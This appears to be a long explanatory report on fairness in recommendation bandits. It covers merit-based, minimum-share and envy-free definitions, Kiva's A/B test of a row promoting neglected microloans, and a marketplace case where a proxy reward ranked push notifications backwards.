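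### Never favouring a worse item

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) gives an older, less demanding definition, usually called meritocratic fairness. It requires that "a worse applicant is never favored over a better one", even while the expected rewards are still uncertain. In a recommender, this means that one item may have a higher probability of being shown than another only if its expected reward is higher.

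While the system cannot tell which of the two songs is better, it must show them equally often. With click rates of 10% and 9%, each song needs about 7,000 views before the difference is twice its standard error, and a system that must almost never be wrong needs more. After that, it may show only the better song. The rule therefore protects a musician from early bad luck, but it does not guarantee the weaker song any views in the long run.

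It also slows learning when many items are similar. If the system cannot tell whether song A is better than song B, or B better than C, it must give all three equal probabilities, even if A is clearly better than C. Joseph and colleagues proved that fair learning has strictly higher regret than ordinary learning, and that in some contextual problems the gap is exponential. The gap is manageable when rewards are a linear function of the context, and *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), by the same group, improved the guarantees for that case. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes later versions, including one that compares actions by their long-term reward.

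### A minimum share for every item

*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that lets the operator set a minimum fraction of views for each arm, regardless of merit. If an arm has fallen too far behind its minimum, the system shows that arm. Otherwise, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses. The guarantee holds at every moment, whichever bandit algorithm the operator uses.

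Patil and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that meets the minimums. With a standard upper-confidence-bound method, this regret stops growing once the system has run long enough, probably because the guaranteed views keep supplying data on every arm and the bandit needs little further exploration.

With a 20% minimum, the two songs get 80% and 20% of views, and the service loses 2% of its clicks. But the same minimum would also give 20% of views to a song that only 1% of people click, and the service would then lose 18% of its clicks. The minimums also cannot add up to more than 100%, so with 10,000 songs the average minimum cannot exceed one view in 10,000.

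Fixed shares suit a few groups better than a long catalogue, and some operators already owe them by contract. Chinta, Vinh Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, describe such a system for financial content at the bank JPMorganChase. It gives each category a target share of the top position and adjusts the scores from an existing click model:

adjusted score = predicted score + α × (target share − share so far) × uncertainty / (views remaining)

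The algorithm boosts categories that have fallen behind their target share of views. The boost is larger where the click model is unsure, since overruling a doubtful prediction probably loses less engagement. In a simulation with five categories and targets of 20% each, the total deviation from the targets fell from 0.247 to 0.024, with an estimated engagement loss of 2.6%. Always promoting the category furthest behind eliminated the deviation but lost 11.7%. With predictions learned from the KuaiRand video logs, the algorithm's loss was only 0.19%, although the shares were also less unequal to begin with. These losses are the model's estimates, because no user saw the new rankings. The correction weakened as the number of categories grew, reducing the deviation by 94% with three categories and 77% with ten.

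### Checking whether users envy one another

The third definition protects the audience. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, call a system envy-free if every user likes their own recommendations at least as much as they would like anyone else's, within a small tolerance ε:

u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε, for all users m and n

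Here u_m(π_n) is the average reward that user m would get from user n's recommendations. The definition allows people to receive very different recommendations if that is what they prefer.

The audit treats other users' policies as the arms of a bandit. At each step, it gives the user either their normal recommendation or the one another user would have received in the same situation. This experiment is needed because ordinary logs cannot show whether a user would prefer recommendations they never saw. The audit keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each policy and drops a policy once the data show that it isn't better than the user's own by more than ε. It reports envy if another policy is clearly better, and no envy if no policies are left to test. It returns to the user's usual recommendations whenever their average reward might fall below a set fraction of normal.

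Testing every user against every other would be impossible on a large service, so the researchers relax the guarantee. They certify with 95% confidence that at least 90% of users envy no more than 10% of the others. This requires testing 41 users against 75 others each, however many people use the service.

But each of the 41 needs many recommendations. In theory, the number of recommendations needed for one comparison is roughly one divided by the square of the gap in reward. A gap of 0.05 therefore takes about 400 recommendations, and 75 such comparisons take about 30,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Someone who sees 20 recommendations a day would need about four years. The researchers also warn that showing one person another's recommendations may raise privacy problems.

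In simulations on Last.fm and MovieLens data, there was no envy when the recommender was so simple that it gave everyone the same list. A list of the most popular items is therefore envy-free, even if it serves people badly. Envy appeared when the model captured some tastes but not others, and decreased as the model improved.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue against making everyone equally satisfied, since the easiest way may be to serve some people worse. When they enforced equal satisfaction on the Last.fm data, total reward fell by 10%, and 61% of users envied someone by more than the tolerance. In *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Labille and colleagues (2020) instead aim to equalize the average rewards of groups, such as the learning gains of male and female students from recommended videos. Their version of LinUCB tracks how much each video contributes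 to the gap and adjusts that video's score. The bound on its regret exceeds LinUCB's only by a constant. Equal averages make more sense for education than for music, because a school has a reason to care whether one group learns less, whatever each student would have preferred to watch.

### A case in which the definitions disagree

Suppose Ana clicks song A 9% of the time and song B 6% of the time. Ben clicks A 9% of the time but B only 1% of the time. The table shows three policies, the last of which uses the click rate as merit.

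| Policy | Ana's views of A and B | Ben's views of A and B | Ana's click rate | Ana's click rate with Ben's recommendations | B's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better song | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 20% minimum | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Proportional to merit | 60% / 40% | 90% / 10% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 25% |

All three policies are meritocratic, because nobody sees the worse song more often than the better one. The first two are also free of envy. Proportional merit gives song B the most exposure, but Ana would rather have Ben's recommendations, because she also likes the other song and so gets less of her favorite than he does. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved more generally that shares in proportion to each user's tastes can create envy, while giving every user the same fixed shares of each category cannot. An operator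 that wants to protect both musicians and listeners has to decide which group should be worse off in a case like Ana's.

### Whose clicks, and whose needs

A song's average click rate can also hide differences between listeners. The second song's 9% could come from a tenth of listeners who click it 45% of the time and others who click it 5% of the time. Showing it to that tenth loses no clicks, and it then needs no guarantee. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) shows that a system with no information about the current user keeps losing reward at a constant rate whenever the overall favorite isn't best for some group. In its example, two thirds of users value only one item and one third value only another, so the best single choice earns two thirds of what a group-aware system would.

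People belong to several groups at once, so eight book clubs can produce up to 256 combinations of membership, most of which will have little data. Ling and Ziani compared a separate bandit for each combination with bandits that pool data across groups. Pooling generally learned faster in a simulation based on the book site Goodreads, where they set each combination's tastes to an average of its clubs' tastes. Separate bandits did better in a simulation based on board-game ratings, where the combinations had tastes of their own. An operator would therefore have to test whether the tastes of mixed groups on its own service are close to an average of their groups' tastes.

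Providers also have different goals. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, point out that a new brand may mainly want to be seen, while an established one wants sales. Their method gives each provider a value for a view and a value for a sale, and counts a ranking as fair if the ratio of total gain to expected gain is the same for every provider. Suppose 4% of views lead to a sale. A new brand that values a view at 1 and a sale at 10 gains 1.4 per view, and an established brand that values a view at 0.1 and a sale at 50 gains 2.1. If both expect the same total gain, the new brand should get 60% of the views. In simulations, their algorithm balanced relevance and this kind of fairness better than existing methods. In a real marketplace, though, a seller could get more views by understating what a view is worth to it.

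Even with an agreed goal, the choice of measure can decide which system looks fairer. Suppose one system divides 12 views among four musicians as 0, 4, 4 and 4, and another divides them as 2, 2, 2 and 6. Both have a Gini index of 0.25, although the first leaves one musician with no views and the second gives one musician half of them. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend the Generalized Entropy Index, which has an adjustable setting that shifts the emphasis from the least exposed providers to the most exposed. The first system looks worse at low settings, and the second looks worse at high settings. On three real data sets, the order of the methods they compared often reversed as the setting changed.

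### When past exposure or prejudice shapes merit

The main weakness of merit-based exposure is that the system learns merit from clicks. If a song has a poor record only because few people have seen it, the fair algorithms can correct this by continuing to show it, but they cannot correct a click rate that is low for an unjust reason.

Suppose two equally good songs would each get clicks from 10% of viewers, but some listeners avoid the second because of the musician's name, which lowers its click rate to 8%. If merit equals the click rate, the second song gets 44% of the views and 36% fewer clicks than the first, because the prejudice reduces both its views and the share of viewers who click. If merit is the click rate raised to the tenth power, the second song gets under 10% of the views and 91% fewer clicks. The fairness regret can be zero in both cases.

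Past exposure can do the same if people click on what they recognise. Suppose familiarity makes a song's click rate proportional to the fifth root of its share of views. If two songs start with 55% and 45% of views and merit is the click rate raised to the tenth power, successive updates move the larger share to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96%. If merit equals the click rate, the shares move towards equality. A steep merit function loses fewer clicks but can bring back the winner-takes-all result that the algorithm was meant to prevent.

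The experiments by Wang and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because earlier exposure does not affect which class a biological example belongs to, and Yahoo had chosen the logged articles at random. Other evidence suggests that items' exposure can be far out of proportion to their merit. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof, 2022) simulated three bandits that recommend lists of 20 items. In 50,000 lists drawn from 2,000 books, one of the bandits never showed 85% of the books. Across the three, the items shown most often were not the ones that users clicked most reliably.

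Mansoury and colleagues changed the reward so that a click low on the list counts for more than one at the top, and ignoring an item at the top lowers the reward more than ignoring one lower down. For one bandit, this raised clicks by about 1% on the book data and lowered the Gini index of exposure from 0.71 to 0.68. For another, it lowered clicks by 4% on film data. Correcting for position helps a little but leaves most of the inequality in exposure in place.

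The order in which users see items also matters. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) models users who follow a creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. A creator gains nothing from being shown after a better one, so creators with equal views can have unequal chances of gaining followers. The proposed remedy is to show each pair of creators in both orders to equal groups of new users. With three creators and k users for each of the six ordered pairs, the best creator gets 4k followers, the second 3k and the third 2k, so the ranking by followers matches the ranking by quality.

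In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs with this method. A fair outcome means, for example, that the fifth-best creator is among the five most followed. The lowest rate for any creator was 57% with a system that favors popular creators and 58% with one that recommends at random. The advantage disappeared when the simulation began with about 5% of the historical ratings from MovieLens, because users who already follow someone good ignore the new comparisons. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on who is best, which is unlikely in music.

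Meritocratic fairness has the same weakness as proportional merit, because it also defines the better item by its expected reward. An envy audit takes users' preferences as given and does not protect musicians. Only a minimum share is unaffected by biased clicks, but it also ignores genuine differences in quality. An operator could give every item a small minimum share and divide the remaining views in proportion to merit, or could replace clicks with a measure that prejudice affects less, such as whether people who start a song finish it.

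### What a live test would have to measure

The evidence for these methods comes from proofs, simulations and replayed logs, and none of the papers reports a test on live users. The loss in clicks would be fairly easy to measure with an A/B test. For the two songs, the test would need about 63,000 views in each group to reliably detect a 4.7% loss, and about 210,000 to detect a 2.6% loss. A service that ranks a whole list for each user would need a different algorithm, such as the Gini-based bandit that Do and colleagues designed for rankings.

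The benefit to musicians is harder to measure, because the operator would have to split the songs as well as the users, as the Google researchers did with videos, and then follow the musicians for months to see whether more of them keep releasing music.

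## Kiva: a non-profit that gave neglected loans their own row

Kiva, a non-profit in San Francisco, tested a simpler way to share out exposure on live visitors than the algorithms in the previous section. It left its existing recommendations unchanged and added a row of loans that lenders were neglecting.

Kiva's website lets members of the public lend small sums, usually $25, to people who struggle to borrow elsewhere. By early 2026, Kiva had reached 6 million people in 79 countries with loans totalling $2.4 billion, as Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues report in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026). The money came from 2.1 million lenders, and the repayment rate is 96.4%. In most countries Kiva works through a lending partner, a local organisation such as a microfinance institution that supports the borrowers and handles the payments. Kiva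 recommends loans to lenders, so the loans are the items, the lenders are the users and the borrowers are the providers.

### How the bandit arranges the page

Kiva shows loans in labelled rows, much as Spotify shows playlists. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at the time of the test. One row held personal recommendations. Others held loans to groups of borrowers, loans from countries the visitor had lent to before, or loans that needed only a little more money. Each row contained 11 to 20 loans, and a visitor saw four before paging right.

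The bandit treated each of about 20 available rows as an arm and filled ten places from the top of the page down, using Thompson sampling with a Beta distribution for each row. The reward was whether someone who saw the row added one of its loans to their basket. According to *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023), Kiva chose the rows and their order "dynamically but globally", so the layout adapted over time but not to each lender. The row of personal recommendations usually came first.

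With only 20 arms and one set of estimates for everyone, this bandit needs far less data than Spotify's Bart, which had to learn about individual playlists and labels. But it doesn't choose which loans a row contains. Every row except the personal one listed its loans by popularity, which favours loans that already have attention. Ten rows with four visible loans each also show at most 40 of the thousands of loans on the site.

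### Loans that stall

Kiva normally lists a loan for 30 days, or until lenders have funded it in full. Burke and colleagues found that most loans reach their target within four days. After that, interest drops to a low level and stays there until just before the deadline, when it rises slightly. Kiva contributed to this pattern by favouring new loans and loans about to expire in its promotion. A loan that wasn't funded in the first few days could wait weeks for interest to rise again.

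*Rule Forest* (2025) finds that only 4.4% of a random sample of 5,000 loans that Kiva posted between 2006 and 2018 expired without full funding. Kiva's team was mainly concerned with how long loans waited for funding, and defined fairness as every loan taking about the same time to fund.

Faster funding mostly helps later borrowers. Smith and colleagues explain that lending partners commonly pay borrowers before the money arrives from Kiva. Slow funding therefore ties up the partner's capital. If its loans take ten days to fund instead of 20, a partner can advance the same money to twice as many borrowers, provided that enough people want loans. This doesn't apply to borrowers in the United States, because Kiva lends to them directly.

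Kiva estimated that promoting neglected loans could fund 2,000 more loans a year. The public data behind the *Rule Forest* sample cover about 1.4 million loans over 13 years, or roughly 108,000 a year. At a failure rate of 4.4%, about 4,700 of those would expire. Funding 2,000 more would therefore raise the total by under 2%, but it would rescue more than two fifths of the expiring loans. The comparison is rough because the averages come from before the test.

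### Choosing the loans for the row

Each day, Kiva predicts which loans are least likely to reach their target that day. It uses 30 models, one for each day of the listing period, because a loan's age strongly affects its chances. The inputs are 74 facts about the loan and its traffic, such as how many people have viewed it. Software that chooses the model type automatically (AutoML) usually picked gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Few loans complete in the middle of the listing period, so loans at that stage should tend to get the highest failure scores without a special rule.

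Kiva then holds a lottery. It draws a pool of 100 loans, with chances in proportion to

(the loan's failure score) / (the sum of all loans' failure scores)

and shows the 20 loans in the pool with the highest scores.

Suppose the site lists 2,000 loans, of which 500 have stalled and score about 0.9, while the rest average 0.3. The stalled loans account for half of the total score, so they take about 50 of the 100 places in the pool and all 20 in the row. Each stalled loan has about a one in ten chance of entering the pool on a given day, so roughly the 200 highest-scoring loans share the row over time. If Kiva displayed the 20 highest-scoring loans instead, the same ones could fill the row day after day, leaving out the loan ranked 21st.

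DataRobot, which sells AutoML software, helped Kiva with the models through a programme for non-profits. In DataRobot's press release, Pradeep Ragothaman, Kiva's director of data science, said that Kiva previously had no systematic way to direct lenders to loans that were getting too little attention. According to GlobalGiving, Kiva's own data scientists and software engineers also worked on the project. So even with donated tools, a single row needed staff who could collect the traffic data, score every loan daily and connect the results to the website.

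### Why Kiva added a row instead of changing the ranking

Burke and colleagues preferred to put neglected loans in a separate row rather than mix them into Kiva's existing rows, because lenders who were not interested could ignore the new row and the rest of the page would still work as regular users expected.

Most research on Kiva's data has instead studied re-ranking each lender's recommendations to favour protected groups of loans. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) tests one such system, SCRUF, on 110,371 past lending actions by 4,005 lenders. The protected groups were large loans (about 4% of the total) and loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. With re-ranking, a researcher has to decide in advance which groups need help and how much to change each lender's list. Kiva's row doesn't require a list of groups, because the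 models score loans one by one. However, re-ranking can match a neglected loan to a lender who might like it, which the lottery can't do because it ignores who is looking.

The offline approach also has a gap in its data. Hapek (2021) points out in *A Fairness-based Recommender System for Charitable Lending Platform Kiva* that an earlier test of SCRUF left out loans that had received no funding, the ones lenders treated worst. Hapek's proposal for Kiva, which is closer to the lottery, classifies loan applications and then uses epsilon-greedy to recommend a more varied set that favours disadvantaged applicants.

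### The test in 2021

Kiva ran a 20-day A/B test. It switched off the layout bandit for the sessions in the test and put the rows in a fixed order, based on how often each had led to a basket in the past. Both groups saw the personal row first. The control group saw the row of group loans second, which was the second-best performer on the site, while the test group saw the new row, labelled "Spotlighted by Kiva", in that position. The other nine rows were the same for both groups.

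| Visitors | Basket rate of the new row, compared with the row it replaced |
|---|---|
| Not logged in | 126% higher |
| Logged in | 38% higher |

Both differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. None of the other nine rows showed a significant change. Kiva made the new row permanent and added it to the rows that the bandit can choose.

The larger percentage gain, among visitors who weren't logged in, probably matters less. Logged-in visitors are much more likely to lend, while many of the others are only exploring. If the row of group loans led to a basket in 4% of logged-in sessions and 0.5% of the rest, the new row would add about 1.5 baskets per 100 logged-in sessions and only 0.6 per 100 other sessions. Burke and colleagues publish the relative gains but not the underlying rates, so we can't tell how many extra baskets Kiva gained.

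The test also can't separate the effect of the loans from the effect of their label. "Spotlighted by Kiva" sounds like an endorsement from a trusted charity, and the row was new. At Spotify, the same playlist often had a different stream rate under a different label. Kiva could have checked by showing random loans under the same label, or the same neglected loans under a plainer label.

### Could the other rows have lost baskets?

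Burke and colleagues conclude that both fairness and engagement improved. That conclusion depends partly on the other nine rows having lost nothing. The change in those rows was not statistically significant, but they could still have lost something.

If each group had 100,000 sessions and every row led to a basket in 1% of them, a row's rate would have to fall by about 11% before the difference became significant at the 1% level. Yet a fall of just over 4% in each of the other nine rows would cancel out a 38% gain in the tenth. Kiva could have looked for such a loss by comparing total baskets per session between the groups, or by deciding beforehand how large a loss it would accept and testing whether it could rule out a larger one.

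The researchers contrast their result with the 2018 Spotify study, which estimated that choosing music purely for fairness would lower satisfaction. They suggest that the trade-off may partly be an artefact of experiments on historical data. However, the two studies measured different changes. Spotify estimated the effect of replacing what a listener hears, while Kiva changed one row in ten and let people skip it. Kiva's lenders also come to the site to help people, and Burke and colleagues expected them to welcome such a row. Shoppers might react differently to a row of products that nobody is buying.

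### From baskets to funded loans

Kiva's stated goal was to even out funding times, but the test measured loans added to baskets. Burke and colleagues chose this measure because adding a loan to the basket is the step most directly tied to the recommendations, while people decide whether to complete a loan for many reasons. The measure is reasonable for comparing two rows, but it doesn't show that stalled loans reached their targets sooner. *Case Study*, a summary of DataRobot's account of the project, reports that Kiva's funding rate rose but gives no figure.

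An A/B test that splits only the visitors cannot measure the effect on funding time, because both groups fund the same loans. Kiva would have to split the loans too, as Google's researchers did with videos. The lottery makes this fairly easy, because chance decides which loans with similar scores enter the pool. Kiva could then compare funding times for the loans that entered and those that did not.

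Even that comparison would miss displacement. A lender with $25 who chooses a spotlighted loan may be passing over another one, so the row may only move money between loans. That could still be worthwhile if the money moves from loans that would have been fully funded in two days to loans that would have expired. To find out whether the row increases total lending, Kiva would need to compare the amount lent per visitor in the two groups.

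The row's success could also make the models that choose its loans less accurate. If Kiva retrains them on recent data, that data will include loans that completed because they were in the row. Similar loans would then get lower failure scores and less promotion, although they still need it. Recording which loans were in the row, and using that as a model input, would reduce the problem.

The row also has no guaranteed place on the page. Once Kiva switched the bandit back on, the new row's position depended, like any other row's, on how often lenders added its loans to their baskets. If lenders tired of it, the bandit would show it less often, however many loans had stalled. Burke and colleagues reported in 2022 that the row appeared regularly, and Smith and colleagues described it as still available in 2023. A fixed minimum share, like the one that Patil and colleagues propose, would protect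 the row if its appeal faded. The bandit's contribution is also unknown, because the researchers did not compare it with the fixed order that replaced it during the test.

### Which loans deserve the help?

Giving a row to loans that are slow to get funded treats slow funding as the unfairness to correct. Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams and found at least four ideas of fairness. Some employees wanted the best consequences, which could mean favoring either the loans that change lives most or those most likely to be repaid. Some wanted equal opportunity for people excluded from finance. Some described fairness from the lenders' perspective, as a question of which borrowers deserve a loan. Others spoke of Kiva's duties but disagreed about what those were.

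The choice between these ideas can reverse who gets promoted. Women have less access to finance than men in much of the world, and eight interviewees mentioned recommending loans to women or to borrowers in low-income countries as a way to close such gaps. On Kiva, though, lenders prefer women. Hapek's review cites a 2012 statistical study that found loans to women funded significantly faster than loans to men, so a row that favours slow loans will tend to promote men, all else being equal. One employee saw a case for this, because in some countries a man may be the only earner in his household. Small businesses in the United States raise a similar question, because their owners are better off than most Kiva borrowers but their loans attract lenders slowly.

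Loans are slow to fund partly because of lenders' prejudice or taste. Employees told the interviewers that some lenders would not fund beauty salons because these didn't feel important, and that lenders were less interested in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia. In one study that Hapek reviews, lenders favoured borrowers who were more attractive, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Unlike merit-based exposure, Kiva's row works against such preferences, because a loan that lenders avoid for a bad reason gets a higher failure score.

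But the row also helps loans that lenders avoid for a good reason. Some may be riskier, and one employee worried that lenders would feel "betrayed or misled" if Kiva steered them towards risky loans and they lost money. Of two studies in Hapek's review on whether lenders take risk into account, one found that riskier loans took longer to fund and the other found no effect.

Several employees were uneasy about intervening at all. One asked whether promoting particular loans was "playing God" instead of letting the market decide. Another replied, in effect, that Kiva already decides a great deal, because it sets the rules for which loans appear and wrote the algorithm that presents them. "We are responsible for proper rulemaking," this employee said. Intervention also has a practical limit, because if lenders feel pushed and leave, there is less money for everyone.

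Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues later asked how Kiva might measure fairness. Between December 2024 and June 2025 they held workshops with nine employees, who designed search results for a new lender and emails for an existing one. One participant suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another wanted lenders to choose whether to pick loans themselves or let Kiva pick for them.

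The groups agreed on indicators more easily than on what the indicators meant. The most popular were lender conversion (how many lenders become regular users) and the funding rates of loans that are nearly complete or about to expire. Neither would reveal much about loans stuck in the middle of the month, which the spotlight row was meant to help. One participant doubted that equal funding speed, the goal of the 2021 project, measured fairness at all. The researchers plan to put the indicators on a dashboard for Kiva's staff to discuss, with no overall score.

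### The missing lenders and borrowers

At the start of the project, Tulane University, which employs one of the researchers, announced interviews and focus groups with "diverse stakeholders". The published studies, however, rely on Kiva's employees to represent the other stakeholders. Smith and colleagues also interviewed one lender and one employee of a lending partner, but only as pilots for later work, and left both interviews out of the analysis.

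The closest substitute for lenders' views is a set of interviews with 30 students at an American university, which Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) report in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*. The interviews used Kiva as the example. Very few students had ever thought about fairness to the people whose items a system recommends, though many said it mattered once the interviewers raised it. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) describes the designs the students saw. One changed the ranking to favour some borrowers without telling the lender, one put a general notice at the top of the page, and one explained each promoted loan separately. The students generally rejected the first design, and some called hidden promotion manipulative.

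A labelled row partly meets that objection, because lenders can see that Kiva chose the loans and can scroll past them. But the label "Spotlighted by Kiva" doesn't give the reason. "These loans may not reach their target without more lenders" would, though it might also change how many people lend. Smith and colleagues later wrote that lenders had responded well to a short fairness explanation, but the people interviewed were students asked to imagine being lenders.

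Accounts of real lenders come mainly from Kiva's own publicity. Kiva's *‘I trust the algorithm’* (2024) profiles a software engineer who has made over 900 loans and is happy to follow the site's suggestions. His first 27 loans all went to Uganda, where his family had adopted a child, and he has since lent in 75 countries. He is one enthusiast whom Kiva selected, so his case is weak evidence about lenders in general. But for anyone who lends as he does, Kiva's suggestions largely determine which borrowers get their money.

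Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain why lenders and borrowers are hard to include. Privacy rules keep the researchers from seeing who the lenders are, and interviewing borrowers around the world raises problems of language, logistics and ethics. They suggest working through local partners, or letting people contribute remotely in their own time. They warn that the most vocal and available people could then have too much influence, leaving out some of the borrowers Kiva most wants to reach.

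## A marketplace's notifications: when the measured reward points the wrong way

Kiva's test counted loans added to baskets, not loans funded. Most operators need a proxy reward like this, and a badly chosen one can lead a bandit to worsen the real outcome. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly chosen reward on a large consumer marketplace. The researchers work at Thumbtack, an American marketplace company.

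For several weeks the marketplace picked almost at random among about five versions of a push notification, a message that appears on a user's phone. It wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days. A bandit can't wait that long after every message, so its reward was a signal the marketplace could observe the same day. For confidentiality, the researchers don't reveal what the signal was, and they publish only relative figures.

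Messages that produced more of the signal tended to produce fewer conversions, even though users who gave the signal were more likely to convert. Across messages, the rank correlation between signal and conversions was about −0.8, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A bandit that maximises this signal therefore tends to favour messages that convert poorly. When the team measured the signal over a longer period, the correlation became positive.

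### How a good predictor can be a bad reward

Suppose a marketplace sends two messages to 10,000 people each.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 800 (8%) | 500 (5%) |
| Purchases | 100 (1.0%) | 140 (1.4%) |
| Purchases by people who clicked | 40 (5% of them) | 30 (6% of them) |
| Purchases by people who did not click | 60 (0.65% of them) | 110 (1.16% of them) |

Among people sent message A, those who click are nearly eight times as likely to buy as those who don't, and for message B they are about five times as likely. Clicks therefore predict purchases under both messages, but a bandit that maximises clicks will send message A almost every time, and the marketplace will get 60% more clicks and 29% fewer purchases than if it always sent B.

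Across users, clicks and purchases are positively correlated partly because people who are about to buy tend to click on whatever the marketplace sends them. The bandit can only choose which message each user gets, so the comparison that matters is between messages. Most of the purchases in the example also come from people who never click. Someone might read message B on a locked phone, remember that the boiler needs a service, and open the app two days later. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox.

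The bandit will also settle on message A long before anyone notices the problem. A test would need about 1,100 people per message to reliably detect the difference in clicks, but about 11,600 per message, plus a 30-day wait, to detect the difference in purchases.

The same thing can happen with satisfaction instead of purchases. Regular users may click more and also like the service more, while the headline with the most clicks disappoints the most people. A correlation between clicks and satisfaction across users therefore doesn't show that maximising clicks will increase satisfaction. Purchases are an imperfect measure of satisfaction too, because people can regret what they buy, and someone who finds the messages annoying may turn them off.

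### Five checks before trusting a reward

Lee and colleagues propose that teams run five checks on a candidate reward, in order, before trusting any estimate of how much it will help.

1. Alignment. Rank the messages by average reward and by average outcome. If the two rankings clearly run in opposite directions, reject the reward.
2. Need for a contextual bandit. Compare it with always sending the best single message and with a bandit that ignores context. If either does as well, the extra complexity isn't worth it.
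3. Learnability. Replay the log step by step to see how fast a bandit would learn from the reward. A reward that few users ever produce teaches slowly.
4. Honest uncertainty. With five messages, a policy that makes a single choice for each user matches only about a fifth of the logged sends, so the data may be unable to confirm a small gain.
5. Delay. Add up the wait for the reward, the time needed to enrol enough users and the wait for the final outcome. With a seven-day reward, two weeks of sending and a 30-day outcome, the earliest trustworthy result comes after 51 days. More traffic can shorten only the two weeks.

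The researchers tested the checks on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. In one simulation, a proxy had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome across users and −1.0 across messages. Maximising the proxy meant choosing the worst message, which produced half as many conversions as random choice. In another simulation, the best message was the same for everybody, so personalising could not help. A contextual bandit still beat random choice by 11.6%, because it avoided the weak messages. A team that compared the bandit only with random choice could easily mistake this gain for a benefit of personalisation.

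A third simulation compared two rewards that had the same best policy, one observed every time and the other only 10% of the time. A standard estimate from the whole log showed no difference between them. When the team replayed the log the way a bandit would have received the data, the reward observed every time was 50 percentage points ahead early on.

The alignment check can miss a bad reward. Lee and colleagues also tested it on public data about forest types, using a classifier's confidence as the proxy and gradually distorting it with a common adjustment for rare classes. At a moderate level of distortion, maximising the proxy did 27% worse than the best fixed choice, but the correlation between arms was still +0.21. The correlation turned negative only at higher levels. They therefore treat a positive correlation as enough to justify a live test, but not as proof that the reward is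 safe.

### How strong the marketplace's evidence is

The researchers call the original study "underpowered" and treat it as an anecdote. With only five messages, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower about one time in 15. The researchers are confident that the messages differed in conversions, but much less confident that the signal ranked them backwards. They are similarly cautious about their other findings from that study, including that learning was faster with the more frequent reward, that only the contextual policy beat random choice, and that this policy gained almost nothing from personalisation.

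The marketplace then ran a live test with the reward that the checks had favoured. LinUCB chose between five messages, except in 10% of sends, where the message was chosen at random. In those random sends, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, which is consistent with the earlier reversal. Adding a component based on user sessions roughly tripled the share of users who produced a usable signal, without changing which messages the policy chose. But the messages performed so similarly that the researchers consider the 25-day ranking low-powered as well.

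The test did not improve the marketplace's main business measure. Lee and colleagues think this is because the messages did about equally well in the group of users that produced most of the conversions. No reward can help a bandit choose between equally good options. In the one group where the messages performed differently, the bandit beat random choice by 43%. That result is statistically significant, but the researchers call it exploratory because it concerns a single subgroup. They also didn't randomly assign users to the old or new reward, so the live test can't show whether changing the reward raised conversions.

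Complete reversals are probably uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks would have led to the same launch decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions are mostly changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. When Facebook began sending people only the notifications relevant to them, they spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

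These comparisons mostly track one measure over time, such as activity now and activity later. The marketplace compared two different measures, which can diverge more easily. The experts also warned that short-run measurements of an outcome can be a poor guide when the outcome is a rare event, such as a travel booking. Many marketplace purchases are also rare events.

### Clicks, surveys, return visits and listening

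An operator that wants to satisfy people has several possible rewards, and the quickest ones tend to be the furthest from satisfaction.

| Reward | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Within seconds | Ignores whether the person was glad they clicked |
| Survey about one item | Within minutes, from the few who answer | Answers depend on the wording and on who replies |
| Return visit | After a day to several months | Hard to credit to any one recommendation |
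| Long-term listening | After up to 60 days | Favours habits over things that people enjoy once |

Clicks do carry useful information. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier workshop with people from seven large platforms. In experiments on these platforms, people with mostly chronological feeds spent less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it than people whose feeds were ranked largely by predicted engagement. But many participants had found that engagement and quality were negatively related. In 2012 YouTube went from maximising clicks alone to also counting watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but more people kept using the service in the long term.

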